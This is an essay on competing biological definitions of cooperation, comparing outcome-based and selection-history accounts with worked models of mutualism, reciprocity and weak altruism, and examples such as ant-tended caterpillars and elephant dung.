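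Another advantage of an outcome definition is that it is neutral about causes. Fewell and Bronstein (2025), in *Mutualism and division of labour*, want ecologists to describe a relationship before asking who gains from it. One of their examples is a woolly bat that roosts in a pitcher plant. The plant's hooded shape hides the bat, and the bat's droppings fall into the funnel and supply the plant with nitrogen. The bat's part resembles the elephant's, except that the bat gets a roost from the plant it feeds. An ecologist can establish that both benefit without knowing whether selection ever shaped either one's behaviour to benefit the other.

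A drawback of defining cooperation by its outcome is that benefits change with circumstances. Fewell and Bronstein describe snapping shrimp that live inside sea sponges and defend them. The shrimp clearly gain from the shelter, but the sponge's gain depends on how many predators are nearby, so the relationship ranges from mutualism to one where only the shrimp benefit. If cooperation requires both to gain, the same shrimp could be cooperating in one place and not in another while behaving identically in both.

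Requejo-Martínez also objects that definitions that depend on selection exclude helpful behaviour that selection is removing. An act can benefit its recipient, and even its actor, yet decline because it raises the actor's fitness by less than the population's average gain. This situation is common in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, game theorists call the act that helps the partner "cooperating", and selection eliminates it when pairing is random and partners are unrelated and don't meet repeatedly. Under West and colleagues' definition, the act would not be cooperation in that population. They could reply that "cooperating" is just the game theorists' label for one of two moves, but it is hard to ask why cooperation fails to evolve in some conditions if nothing counts as cooperation until selection has favoured it.

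### Whether the definition includes too much

West and colleagues objected that an outcome definition counts the elephant as a cooperator. This is a fair criticism of the version based only on the outcome for the recipient, but not of Dugatkin's or Brosnan and Bshary's.

Some biologists would rather keep the broad definition. They can call the elephant a cooperator and classify the benefit it provides as a by-product, one of the three routes to cooperation that Sachs and colleagues describe. The drawback is that counting waste disposal as cooperation makes cooperation look very common.

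Another reply treats cooperation as a matter of degree. Bull and Rice, whom Requejo-Martínez quotes, wrote in 1991 that a level of cooperation needs an evolutionary explanation only if it departs from a "null" level for that interaction. If elephants would drop as much dung without beetles, they are at the null level, and no evolutionary explanation is needed. This handles the elephant case but gives up some of the neutrality about causes, because asking what elephants would do without beetles is nearly the same as asking West and colleagues' question.

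Bull and Rice admitted that the choice of null level is somewhat subjective, as it is in the case of elephants. Calves eat other elephants' dung to pick up bacteria that they need for digesting plants. Requejo-Martínez suggests that if more dung means more of these bacteria, and the bacteria in turn allow elephants to produce more dung, the case might count as cooperation after all. The null level is hard to set here because it is not obvious how much dung an elephant would normally produce without the bacteria.

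Connor's requirement that at least one party have a trait modified for obtaining benefits from the other also narrows the category, but it too leaves some cases unclear. Connor imagines a bird that eats the flies bothering a cow. If the cow began to call the bird whenever flies landed, Connor would count this as mutualism. But if the cow only moved to a pasture with more birds, an observer might never notice that it had adapted to them. Connor's condition would therefore make an outcome definition harder to apply, which matters to biologists who prefer such a definition for its ease of use.

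Recent reviews mostly use the version in which both parties gain. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, from 2024, defines cooperation between species as interactions that benefit two or more species at the same time, and uses the term as a synonym for mutualism. This definition includes the bacteria but not the elephant, which gets nothing from the beetle. But the same review describes cooperation as an exchange that generally requires investment and therefore has costs. Two species that only dispose of their waste meet the definition without making this usual investment in each other.

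Fewell and Bronstein's 2025 review defines cooperation within social groups as contributing to the group in ways that also bring the contributor some inclusive fitness benefit, which includes gains through relatives. A worker ant that never breeds can therefore benefit from its own work. They reserve "mutualism" for relationships between species in which both gain. They add that partners usually enter a mutualism with traits that have already evolved, and that the relationship seldom creates these traits, though it may later shape them. If that is right, a definition based only on why a trait first arose would exclude much of what ecologists study as mutualism. West and colleagues avoid this by also counting the selection that maintains a trait, but their definition then requires evidence of such selection for each partner.

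## Objections to defining a behaviour by its past

Biologists often need a name for a behaviour before they have evidence about its selection history, which takes time to gather. In his 2013 philosophy dissertation, *Kin Selection*, Jonathan Birch raised this as one of two objections to West and colleagues' definition. He preferred the traditional definition, which counts any behaviour that raises a recipient's fitness as cooperation. But his 2017 book classifies social behaviour by its selection history.

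### The objections of 2013

One of the dissertation's examples of cooperation is the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. These amoebae live alone in the soil until food runs short, then gather into a slug. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk, and the rest release spores from its tip. A biologist who sees this for the first time can tell that the dying cells help the ones above them, but under the selection definition that isn't enough to call it cooperation. Birch objected that biologists typically want to classify a behaviour before they investigate how it evolved, and this definition doesn't let them.

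The objection is fair, but the traditional definition doesn't make classification easy either. It still requires a gain in the recipient's fitness, which Taborsky thought was too strict a requirement. The selection definition also requires evidence that this gain helped the behaviour to evolve or persist. Until biologists have that evidence, they can treat "the amoebae are cooperating" as a hypothesis.

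The dissertation's other objection is that if "cooperation" means behaviour that natural selection favoured for its benefit to others, then selection explains cooperation by definition. Yet it took serious scientific work to discover that selection explains why organisms help one another. Birch thought that link could not be true by definition, because a discovery needs an explanation separate from the thing explained. He noted that Daniel Fisher was apparently the first to make the same argument about adaptation, in 1985.

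This objection seems weaker. Doctors now define malaria as infection with certain parasites, which makes it trivial that parasites cause malaria. But people still had to discover that parasites caused the fevers they had been calling malaria. Likewise, it remains a discovery that selection favoured the amoeba's stalk because of what it does for the spores, and the evidence could have shown otherwise. Biologists who want to state the general finding can say that selection explains most helping, since the definition of "helping" doesn't mention selection.

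A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that the selection definition rules out in advance any cooperation that arose in some other way. For example, a helpful behaviour might become common in a small population by luck, or spread as a custom. The definition may be able to handle customs, because people can copy some more than others. Huneman (2020), in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology*, describes how Birch's later book measures a person's cultural success by the number of apprentices they recruit. If people who share food attract more apprentices, and the apprentices learn to share, then sharing spreads partly because it benefits others. A definition that includes such selection could count this sharing as cooperation, but it would still exclude helpful behaviour that spread by luck, however much good that behaviour did.

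Birch wanted a technical definition of cooperation to cover roughly the same cases as the ordinary idea of living things that appear to help one another or work together towards common goals. Otherwise biologists and the public would be talking about different things, and theorists might lose sight of what they had set out to explain. He conceded that the traditional definition sometimes fails this standard, because it counts fortuitous benefits such as the elephant's dung. He settled for it "on balance", and said the choice didn't matter a great deal, since biologists mostly study help that selection probably favoured for its benefits. That may be true of research on ants and amoebae, but the choice matters more for by-product mutualism, where it usually decides whether there is any cooperation at all.

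### Classifying by recent selection

In *The Philosophy of Social Evolution* (2017), Birch argued for placing a behaviour in Hamilton's table by its recent selection history, rather than by its current effects on fitness, as biologists usually do. Huneman explains that, under this proposal, a behaviour is cooperative if selection has recently maintained it for its benefit to others, whatever its origin.

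Huneman considers the 2017 definition the same as West and colleagues', but it rules out benefits that mattered only in the distant past. West and colleagues' wording left it unclear whether selection in the distant past would be enough, and in 2013 Birch took them to require only that selection favoured the behaviour at some point.

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, applies the historical approach to a diseased ant that leaves its colony to die alone. The ant gives up some of its own prospects and lowers the others' risk of infection, and selection has maintained the behaviour because of what it does for them. Since this description includes the ant's losses and the colony's gains as well as the history, the emphasis on history doesn't seem to make effects irrelevant, although the 2017 book contrasts history with effects.

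The condition about recent selection also keeps biologists from having to count some exploitation as altruism, according to Brusse and Sterelny in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, a 2019 review that shares the book's title. A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick would be an altruist if only present effects mattered, but on Birch's later view it isn't one.

Defining a behaviour by its recent history weakens the objection that biologists need to classify a behaviour before they investigate its past, because present selection is easier to study than a behaviour's origin. But biologists would still have to investigate before they classify, so part of the objection remains.

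Huneman's review also suggests why someone might accept a definition that makes "selection explains cooperation" trivial. Birch had replaced an everyday notion of cooperation, roughly whatever benefits others, with a theoretical one that can support explanations. Huneman says "function" and "adaptation" changed in the same way when biologists recognised that selection was central to both concepts. The change is reasonable because it makes the word more informative about causes. But the dissertation had mentioned the same two words as further cases where technical definitions fit the ordinary idea badly, so biologists gain this information at the expense of ordinary meaning.

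The everyday notion is evidently still useful. In *The philosophy of social evolution*, a 2017 series of blog posts for a wider audience, Birch describes altruism, "roughly speaking", by its effects on reproduction, and leaves the revised definition to a note that refers readers to the book.

### Two theories of function

Birch says that if function depends on recent history, his 2017 scheme in effect classifies behaviours by their function. This connects the dispute about cooperation to an older one about what it means for a trait to be *for* something.

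According to the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the theory in the 1980s, and Williams had earlier used the word "function" in a similar way. The theory explains why warming and filtering air is a function of the nose but holding up spectacles is not, no matter how well noses do it.

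In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues reduce several versions of the theory to four conditions. The bright colours of the male superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, illustrate these conditions. Ancestral males must have varied in colour. Bright males must have attracted mates more often than dull ones, and must have left more offspring as a result than they would have left with dull feathers. Finally, that advantage must have influenced how common bright males are today. If all four conditions hold, attracting mates is a function of the colours. The colours also attract wildlife photographers, but this is not a function because it played no part in the colours' evolution.

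The selection definition of cooperation has the same structure. A benefit to another individual corresponds to the mates, and by-product benefits correspond to the photographers.

Supporters of the theory have had to settle the same details as biologists who define cooperation by selection. Some look to the effects that first made a trait spread, and others to the effects that selection has favoured recently. They also differ over how much an effect must have contributed. Paul Griffiths proposed in 1993 that an effect is a function if a full account of recent selection on the trait has to mention it. Christie and colleagues point out that even a very weak effect could then qualify. Very weak effects also qualify under a literal reading of "at least partially" in the definition of cooperation. Christie and colleagues also mention a proposal that traits can have functions to some degree, which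 would avoid an arbitrary cut-off. The result is odd, though, because an animal whose shelter also helps a sibling might then be one-fifth cooperative if a fifth of the gain came through the sibling.

The main rival is the causal-role theory, which the American philosopher Robert Cummins set out in 1975. On this view, a part's function is whatever it now contributes to some ability of a larger system. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping contributes to the circulation of blood. William Harvey could work that out in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection.

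The causal-role theory has much the same appeal as the outcome definition of cooperation. An ecologist can establish what elephant dung contributes to a grassland without asking why elephants produce it. The theory also has a similar drawback, because almost everything contributes to something. If the ecologist is studying how the grassland supports so many beetles, then feeding beetles is one of the dung's functions there. Causal-role theorists can accept this, since they think a function depends on which ability someone wants to explain. But their theory doesn't distinguish the elephant from an animal that feeds others at its own expense.

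The theories also differ when a trait fails to have its usual effect. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation, but doctors still say that it is for pumping, and selected-effect theory explains why. Birch remarked in 2013 that a meerkat's alarm call is not social behaviour if the meerkat is alone in a laboratory, because nobody is there to receive it. Yet the call is still for warning others if selection favoured it because it had that effect.

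### Whether selected effects explain traits

Supporters of the selected-effect theory say its one great advantage is that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. West and Griffin excluded the two waste-eating bacteria for the same kind of reason. Christie and colleagues doubt that functions explain traits except in fairly simple cases.

Christie and colleagues use the example of the claim that zebra stripes are for deterring biting flies. If flies prefer plain animals and cannot change, striped zebras get fewer bites, leave more offspring and take over, so the function explains the stripes. Now suppose flies can evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common, and most of the animals they feed on are plain. Stripes then reduce bites only because they are rare. If striped animals became the majority, the flies would adapt and stripes would attract them. The stripes have the same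 selected-effect function in both cases, but the explanation of how they evolved differs. Christie and colleagues don't claim that zebra stripes evolved in the second way, only that many traits have evolved through this kind of feedback.

One example from nature is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones out of nest holes, while black-headed finches put more effort into raising their young. There are about three black-headed finches for every red-headed one. The ratio reflects a balance that biologists model with the hawk-dove game, in which "hawks" fight over a prize and "doves" don't.

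Suppose a bird gains 2 by winning the prize and loses 8 by losing a fight. Two hawks that meet average −3 each, since each is equally likely to win or lose. A hawk that meets a dove gains 2 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves that meet average 1 each. If a quarter of the birds are hawks, a hawk averages ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = 0.75, and a dove averages the same, ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Hawks do worse than doves when there are more hawks than this, and better when there are fewer.

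On the selected-effect theory, the function of the red-heads' aggression is to win nest holes. Christie and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the finches are aggressive, or why the two kinds live side by side, because the explanation has to include what happens when red-heads become too common. They add a case that is harder for the theory, in which red-heads settle somewhere first and black-heads arrive later. The red-heads then decline until the two kinds reach a balance. Since the red-heads never did better than black-heads along the way, their aggression has no function under the theory, even though they end up as common as in the first case.

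Helpers and cheats can reach a balance. If bacteria that release a useful enzyme do well when rare and badly when common, then feeding their neighbours is a poor explanation of why 40 per cent of the population releases it. This weakens the case for the selection definition, because calling a behaviour cooperation explains less than it seems to.

This objection doesn't altogether defeat the case for defining a behaviour by its past, since Christie and colleagues accept that selected effects almost always supply some relevant information. A pure by-product benefit, such as the beetles' use of dung, supplies none, whereas a model of the enzyme that left out the neighbours would give the wrong answer. That difference is enough to classify behaviours, even if it doesn't fully explain them.

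### Three test cases

The next table compares three ways to decide whether a behaviour is cooperation: by selection in the distant past, by recent selection, and by present effects. The cases are imaginary.

| Case | Distant history | Recent history | Present effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new mutation makes a bacterium feed its neighbours | No | Not yet | Yes, if only the recipient has to gain |
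| A shrub's sap, once a by-product, now persists because it feeds ants that guard the shrub | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same shrub feeds ants on an island where it needs no guards | Yes | Yes at first, later no | Yes, if only the recipient has to gain |

In the first case, a soil bacterium mutates and begins to release an enzyme that breaks down food outside the cell. The cell loses more by making the enzyme than it gains, but its neighbours get more food. The neighbours don't carry the mutation, so relatedness for this gene is about zero and rb > c fails. After the cell divides a few times, its descendants sit side by side and feed one another. Relatedness is now high, and patches of cells with the enzyme may outgrow patches without it. After some generations, selection has favoured the enzyme because of its benefit to neighbours, and both West and colleagues and Birch in his later work could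 call it cooperation.

The enzyme does the same thing in the first generation as in the hundredth, so it seems strange to say that only the later cells cooperate. It is also unclear when they start. Birch describes Hamilton's rule as a snapshot. If rb exceeds c now, selection favours the behaviour now, whatever happens next. On West and colleagues' present-tense wording, the enzyme might therefore count as cooperation as soon as the rule holds, whereas under a definition based on recent history it counts only after selection has had some effect.

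Few biologists will ever catch a wild mutation in its first generation, but a researcher can create the same situation by engineering a strain to release a nutrient. The strain has no history of selection for helping its neighbours, so on either historical view it isn't cooperating on the first day, however much they gain. The researcher could call this "helping" instead, but the outcome definition is clearly more convenient here.

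In the second case, a shrub oozes sugary sap that seals wounds in its leaves. Ants come to drink the sap and drive away caterpillars. Later the shrub evolves a resin that seals wounds better, so it no longer needs the sap for that. A shrub that oozes sap leaves 20 seeds. One that stops saves enough sugar to make 2 more, but it loses its ants, and caterpillar damage reduces its seeds by 5, so it leaves only 17. Selection therefore removes the shrubs that stop. The sap's distant history shows only that it began as a way to seal wounds, but it persists because it feeds ants.

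Here recent history and present effect agree, and distant history looks like the wrong guide. The sap is an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense, and refusing to call it cooperation because of how it began would tell a biologist little about the shrub today. But a definition based on recent history also requires that some shrubs have stopped oozing sap and done worse. If no such shrub has appeared since the sap evolved, selection has had nothing to remove, and it is debatable whether selection has "maintained" the sap. This problem should be rarer in huge populations of bacteria, where most kinds of mutant turn up often, than among slow-growing shrubs.

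In the third case, seeds of this shrub reach an island that has ants but no caterpillars. The sap still feeds the ants, but the shrub gets nothing in return. Shrubs that ooze sap leave 20 seeds each, and shrubs that have stopped leave 22. If 1 shrub in 1,000 has stopped at the start, offspring take after their parent and all seeds are equally likely to survive, the ratio of stoppers to oozers grows by a tenth in each generation. Stoppers become the majority after about 73 generations. Until then, most of the island's shrubs feed the ants and leave fewer seeds as a result.

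A definition based only on present effects would misleadingly class those shrubs as altruists, because they lose and the ants gain, even though selection is steadily removing the behaviour. Brusse and Sterelny's point about exploitation applies here too, because recent selection never favoured feeding ants at a net loss to the shrub. A definition based on recent history still classes the sap as mutual benefit for the first few generations on the island, although only the ants now benefit. The sap stops counting as cooperation once the generations on the mainland are no longer recent, but nothing about the shrub shows whether that should happen after 10 generations or 70.

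The distant history of the island's shrubs is the least useful for describing what their sap does now, but it explains why they ooze it. Their mainland ancestors benefited from feeding ants, which would not be apparent from the last few generations or from the sap's present effects.

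## How a recipient's benefit can feed back on the actor

The shrubs on the mainland and on the island feed ants in the same way, but only the mainland shrubs get protection in return. Under the selection definition, a by-product becomes cooperation once the recipient's gain starts to affect how selection acts on the behaviour, whether through a return benefit like this one or through shared genes. A small model illustrates how that can happen, using invented numbers rather than results from a published study.

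### A model with a partial return

Imagine an animal that digs a burrow which a neighbour also uses. It can put more or less effort into digging, and x stands for that effort. The digger gains ax directly, and the neighbour gains bx. A share k of the neighbour's gain comes back to the digger, perhaps because a well-sheltered neighbour lives longer and spots more predators. This return is worth kbx. Digging costs x²/2, so each further hour costs more than the one before. The total effect on the digger's fitness is:

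ax + kbx − x²/2

At digging level x, a small increase in digging brings a gain of a + kb and a loss of x per unit of added effort. Selection favours more digging when x is below a + kb and less when x is above it, so the favoured level is x = a + kb.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. If k is 0, the favoured level is 1 and the neighbour gains 2. The level would still be 1 if the neighbour gained nothing or 20, so its gain is a by-product benefit. If k is 0.25, the favoured level rises to 1.5. The next table compares the two levels when k is 0.25.

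| Effect on the digger | Effort of 1 | Effort of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain minus cost | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Return from the neighbour's gain | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1 | 1.125 |

Without the return, the extra 0.5 of effort would lower the digger's fitness by 0.125. The extra effort increases the return by 0.25, which more than offsets this loss. Selection would therefore favour the first unit of digging even without the return, but it favours the extra 0.5 only because the neighbour's gain also benefits the digger.

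In the model, doubling b to 4 leaves the favoured level at 1 when k is 0 but raises it from 1.5 to 2 when k is 0.25. A biologist who can change how much a recipient benefits can therefore test for feedback by looking for a change in the actor's behaviour. That change might take many generations, unless the animal can already adjust its effort to the return it is likely to get.

### When selection would have favoured the act anyway

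In this model, any return raises the favoured level, so the recipient's gain always affects the behaviour. But some acts, such as joining a flock, are all-or-nothing.

Suppose an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1, raises it directly by 1.2, and raises it by another 0.5 through a return benefit that depends on the recipient benefiting. The act would exist even if the recipient didn't benefit, because the actor would still gain 0.2, and this makes the act look like a by-product. But the recipient's benefit also strengthens selection for the act by raising the actor's gain from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes it look like cooperation. Selection for the act is overdetermined, in the sense that the direct benefit would be enough without the return benefit.

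The conflict disappears if the direct gain is only 0.8. The actor then loses 0.2 without the return and gains 0.3 with it, so the recipient's benefit both adds to selection for the act and determines whether it spreads or dies out.

Asking whether the act would exist anyway is the stricter test, but it can give absurd results. If the direct gain and the return benefit are both 1.2, the act would persist if either one were removed. The test then implies that neither explains the act, although the two together do.

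Asking whether the benefit adds to selection avoids this problem, but then even a return of 0.001 to the actor would be enough for a trait to count as cooperation. *What is the problem of evolutionary altruism?*, a philosophical paper about helpful traits, mentions that the young of animals with parental care benefit from their parents' sharp teeth as well as their own. Sharp teeth would have spread without this because they help the animal that has them, and few people would call them cooperative.

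Still, a return that isn't needed for the act to spread can have large effects. Suppose that animals that don't perform the act leave 10 offspring each, that offspring behave like their parent, and that 1 animal in 1,000 performs the act at the start. With only the direct gain, performers leave 10.2 offspring each and become the majority after about 350 generations. With the return as well, they leave 10.7 and become the majority after about 100. If the direct gain later falls from 1.2 to 0.7, the act persists only where the return exists.

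The same paper separates traits whose spread doesn't depend on benefits to others from traits whose spread does. The act with a direct gain of 1.2 is of the first kind, and the act with a direct gain of 0.8 is of the second. The paper also argues that biologists should distinguish evolutionary models by which quantities they need to include, rather than by how large those quantities are. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle the overdetermined case, because a biologist who doesn't know about the return can predict that the act will spread but not how fast.

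The more generous test matches the literal meaning of "at least partially" in West and colleagues' definition, but the stricter test fits their aim better, since gaining 1.2 by giving up 1 already explains the act.

### Where the return comes from

The letter k can stand for quite different processes. If the neighbour is a relative, k is relatedness, and nothing has to come back to the digger itself. The effect on the digger's own reproduction then depends on how close the relationship is:

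| Neighbour | k | Favoured effort | Effect on the digger's own reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | 1.5 | +0.375 |
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Clone | 1 | 3 | −1.5 |

Digging for a half-sibling is mutual benefit and digging for a clone is altruism, but digging for a full sibling is neither, because the digger breaks even. *What is the problem of evolutionary altruism?* argues that the table West and colleagues took from Hamilton has no place for helpers that neither gain nor lose, though their behaviour needs the same sort of explanation as costly help. The selection definition handles these cases better, since the digger does more for any of these relatives than it would for a stranger, and does so because the relative benefits.

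In reciprocity, the partner helps the actor because the actor helped first. Biologists often call this "reciprocal altruism", but West and colleagues point out that an individual that refuses to accept the short-term loss misses the long-term gain, so reciprocity between unrelated partners is mutual benefit. Hamilton also thought the name "reciprocal altruism" was a mistake.

Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, modelled relatedness and reciprocity together. Two individuals meet many times, and each has an inborn preference for helping or not helping. With probability ρ, an individual sets its preference aside and copies what its partner did in the previous round. If helping costs c and gives the partner b, and related individuals meet with the same degree of assortment r whether they help or not, helpers increase when:

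b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ)

If nobody copies, ρ is zero and the condition becomes Hamilton's rule. If the partners are unrelated, r is zero and the benefit must be more than 1/ρ times the cost, so responsiveness takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Adding r and ρ together gives the wrong answer when both are present. If each is one half, their sum is 1, which suggests that any benefit larger than the cost would be enough. The full condition requires a benefit of more than 1.25 times the cost, because a partner who helps in return also bears a cost, and that cost counts against the original helper if the two are related. This adds the rρ term to the condition. A single k is therefore safe when there is one source of return, but misleading when relatives also reciprocate.

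The remaining source is pseudo-reciprocity, where an actor helps a partner and gets more of the partner's by-products in return. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, gives the example of a tree that grows leaves to capture light but also provides shade for animals. An animal that protects the tree keeps the shade, even though the tree can't detect the help or decide to repay it.

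Biologists and psychologists have come up with this idea many times. *Cooperating to show that you care* lists several names for it, including "partnership", "vested interests" and "group augmentation". *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes a "stake index", s, which works much like k. A helper loses c, the recipient gains b, and the helper gets sb back, so the helper gains overall when sb exceeds c.

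A helper has less of a stake in a partner it can easily replace. Barclay models two partners who exchange favours and a third individual who could take the place of either. Suppose each round of favours is worth 2 to each partner and there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. The partnership then lasts five rounds on average, so it is worth 10 to each. Now suppose one partner gets into trouble, and the other can raise the chance that the partner in trouble stays available from 80 to 90 per cent. Giving that help is worth 1 to the helper if there is no replacement, but 0.5 if there is an even chance of finding one.

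These figures assume that nobody sees the help. If others are watching and would stop cooperating with anyone who failed to help, helping is worth 9 without a replacement and 9.5 with an even chance of one. A possible replacement makes the current partner less valuable but a good reputation more valuable. Barclay also describes experiments in which people were more willing to help a cooperative partner if this kept the partner in the game than if it only raised the partner's winnings. They were less willing when a good alternative was available.

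This model shows why reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity are hard to separate in practice. Keeping a partner alive preserves whatever by-products it provides, and may also make it more willing or able to help in return. *Reciprocity versus pseudo‐reciprocity* calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy, and instead proposes measuring how far help depends on what the partner does and how much the helper gains from the partner's survival or reproduction. The same difficulty arises in the wild, for example with superb starlings that help one another raise young.

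These processes are equivalent under the selection definition, because in each of them the recipient's gain contributes to selection for the help. But they lead to different predictions about what would end the help. Help that depends on reciprocity should stop if partners stop reciprocating, while an animal that relies on a tree for shade should keep protecting that tree until it finds another.

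### By-product, invested and purloined benefits

Connor divided benefits into by-products, investments and purloined benefits, which the recipient takes from the provider as a parasite or predator does. The next table also shows how the selection definition would apply to the provider in each case.

| Benefit | How the provider gains, if it does | Does the provider cooperate under the selection definition? |
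|---|---|---|
| By-product | From the act itself | No |
| Invested in relatives (nepotism) | Through the relatives' offspring | Yes |
| Invested through reciprocity | From the partner's investment in return | Yes |
| Invested through pseudo-reciprocity | From the partner's by-products | Yes |
| Purloined | Only if the taker also provides something | No |

Connor's standard is that a by-product adds no cost for the provider. The overdetermined act that costs 1 and directly brings in 1.2 is a by-product by this standard, because the actor would incur the same cost anyway. Connor's standard is therefore close to the stricter of the two tests.

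The burrow that a digger makes bigger than it needs is part by-product and part investment. Connor allowed for such mixtures by distinguishing how a mutualism begins from what it later becomes. If each partner's benefit can start as a by-product, an investment or something purloined, there are six possible pairs. Connor found plausible examples of five, and thought the least likely pair was one in which each party steals from the other and both come out ahead. Selection may then add investment to the original benefit. Connor's term "by-product-investment" fits both the digger and bacteria that release more waste because it feeds a useful partner.

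A relationship based on by-products can also turn into parasitism. If the organism that lives on another's by-products evolves to extract more of them, it may begin to harm its provider.

Partners can also adapt to each other without giving each other anything more. Some rainforest trees grow roots into the mats of living and dead plants on their own branches and collect nutrients from them. Acacias guarded by ants have lost chemical defences that related, unguarded species still have. Connor lists both as ways mutualists become better adapted. Neither adaptation makes the tree a cooperator under the selection definition, because the roots bring the tree nutrients and losing the defences saves the acacia the resources needed to make them. Evidence that two species have adapted to each other is therefore not enough to show that either cooperates.

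### Caterpillars that feed their guards

Many caterpillars of the butterfly family Lycaenidae secrete nutritious droplets. Ants drink the droplets and keep off predators and the wasps whose young feed on caterpillars. One Australian species, *Jalmenus evagoras*, can't survive without its ants, as Connor reports, though the ants can live without the caterpillars. The droplets come from specialised glands and contain sugars and amino acids that the caterpillar could otherwise use. In the model, *a* is probably close to zero, so nearly all the secretion depends on the protection the ants give in return.

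Leimar and Axen (1993), in *Strategic behaviour in an interspecific mutualism*, tested whether caterpillars of the common blue butterfly adjust how much they secrete for ants. They first varied the number of ants that could reach a caterpillar. Caterpillars secreted more when more ants attended them, until extra ants made no difference.

In another experiment, with a different species of ant, the researchers simulated an attack on the caterpillar. It then secreted more droplets, and more ants attended it. Secretion rose more than attendance did, so each ant got more droplets than before, at a time when the caterpillar seemed to need guards most.

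The model predicts this increase if danger makes the ants' protection more valuable, and so raises k. If the droplets were just waste that ants happen to like, a caterpillar would have no obvious reason to release more when attacked. The experiments followed individual caterpillars rather than generations, so they didn't measure selection directly. But a secretion that rises with the need for guards looks designed to obtain them, which is the kind of evidence Williams asked for.

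Bshary and Bronstein (2004), in *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*, explain that biologists can treat such exchanges as markets, in which supply and demand affect how much each partner gives. On this theory, a caterpillar should secrete less when it is in less danger or has plenty of ants. The result of the simulated attack fits the prediction about danger, but the result for different numbers of ants fits less well. Up to a point, caterpillars with more ants secreted more in total. The theory does better at the highest levels of attendance, where the total stopped rising, so each additional ant meant fewer droplets per ant.

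Secreting droplets uses some of a caterpillar's resources. *Aggregation as a cost-reducing strategy for lycaenid larvae* (Axen and Pierce, 1998) suggests that caterpillars can reduce this loss by gathering in groups. Ants send more workers to larger food sources, so a group should attract guards more reliably than a single caterpillar.

Groups also make cheating possible. Connor says that neither party can cheat in pseudo-reciprocity, and this seems right for a single caterpillar and the ants that guard it, because the ants leave if the caterpillar stops secreting. In a group, though, a caterpillar that secretes less than its neighbours may still benefit from the ants they attract. Bshary and Bronstein would call it a cheat, because they use the word for any individual that provides less than the average for its species.

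### Whether the ants cooperate too

The caterpillar clearly meets the selection definition if feeding ants brings it guards. Whether the ants meet it is harder to judge. According to Leimar and McNamara, ants' protection of the insects that feed them can be a by-product of ordinary foraging. Ants that gather at a source of food and attack whatever disturbs them will protect a caterpillar without any selection for doing so. If that is all they do, only the caterpillar cooperates.

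However, a living caterpillar goes on producing food. Colonies that defended their caterpillars more strongly may have kept them longer and raised more young on the droplets. If so, selection favoured the extra defence because it kept the caterpillars alive, and the ants cooperate too. Researchers could look for this by comparing how fiercely ants defend a caterpillar with how fiercely they defend an equally rich drop of sugar water, which can't refill itself. Stronger defence of the caterpillar would suggest investment but not prove it, since the ants might be reacting to something else about the caterpillar.

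Biologists who define cooperation by its outcomes don't need this evidence. Bshary and Bronstein count an act as cooperative if it raises a partner's fitness, even if the act is purely selfish. On their account, both the caterpillar and the ants cooperate. They also explain why the ants need no goodwill or memory of past favours to do their part. An ant benefits from visiting only if the food is worth more than the trip, and visiting is then its best choice.

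As with the waste-eating bacteria, the selection definition can imply that one partner cooperates and the other doesn't. This one-sided answer is more informative, although it sounds odd because "cooperate with" usually works in both directions. If predators and wasps disappeared, selection should reduce the secretion, because the caterpillars would be using resources to feed guards they no longer needed. The ants' foraging should not change while the droplets lasted. Calling the whole interaction cooperation hides that difference, so it is better to say which partner cooperates.

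### Weak altruism

The hardest case for the selection definition may be weak altruism, which West and colleagues themselves use as an example. The helper has more offspring than it would have had without helping, but fewer than its neighbour. The next table shows the actor's offspring in the earlier example, where two neighbours have 10 offspring each and a helper gives up 2 to produce a shared benefit of 6. It also adds the case where both help.

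| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Actor helps | 14 | 11 |
| Actor doesn't help | 13 | 10 |

Helping raises the actor's fitness by 1 whatever the partner does, so this is the same kind of game as by-product mutualism. West and colleagues class helping as mutual benefit, but they also call it "cooperative behaviour" and those who help "cooperators".

It isn't clear that their definition allows this if the partners are unrelated. The helper gives up 2 and receives a share of 3. The partner also gets 3, but none of that comes back to the helper, so k is zero. The helper would still gain 1 if the partner got nothing, and it would do better if it could keep all 6. Nothing in the example suggests that selection favours helping because the partner gains, so the reasoning that excludes the elephant also makes the partner's gain a by-product.

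West and colleagues could answer that "cooperator" is just the usual label for one of the players in such a game. Their argument was about the word "altruism" and doesn't depend on that label. But the example shows how easily even careful authors call something cooperation because of its outcome.

David Sloan Wilson, an American biologist who helped to introduce this use of "altruism" in the 1970s, explains the spread of such helpers differently. In every mixed pair, the helper leaves 11 offspring and its partner leaves 13. Helpers still spread, but only because pairs with more helpers produce more offspring. Wilson regards this as selection between groups, and thinks that calling the behaviour selfish hides helpers' disadvantage within their group.

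The arithmetic supports Wilson up to a point. If half the population helps and pairs form at random, a quarter of the pairs have two helpers and produce 28 offspring each, half are mixed and produce 24, and the remaining quarter produce 20. Helpers then make up just over 52 per cent of the next generation, even though they have fewer offspring than their partners in every mixed pair. West and colleagues would get the same figure by comparing helpers with the whole population, where they average one more offspring than non-helpers. They prefer this comparison because a gene spreads by doing better than its rivals across the breeding population, not just its neighbours. The comparison assumes that offspring compete across the whole population. If each pair's offspring competed only with one another for two places, helpers would decline.

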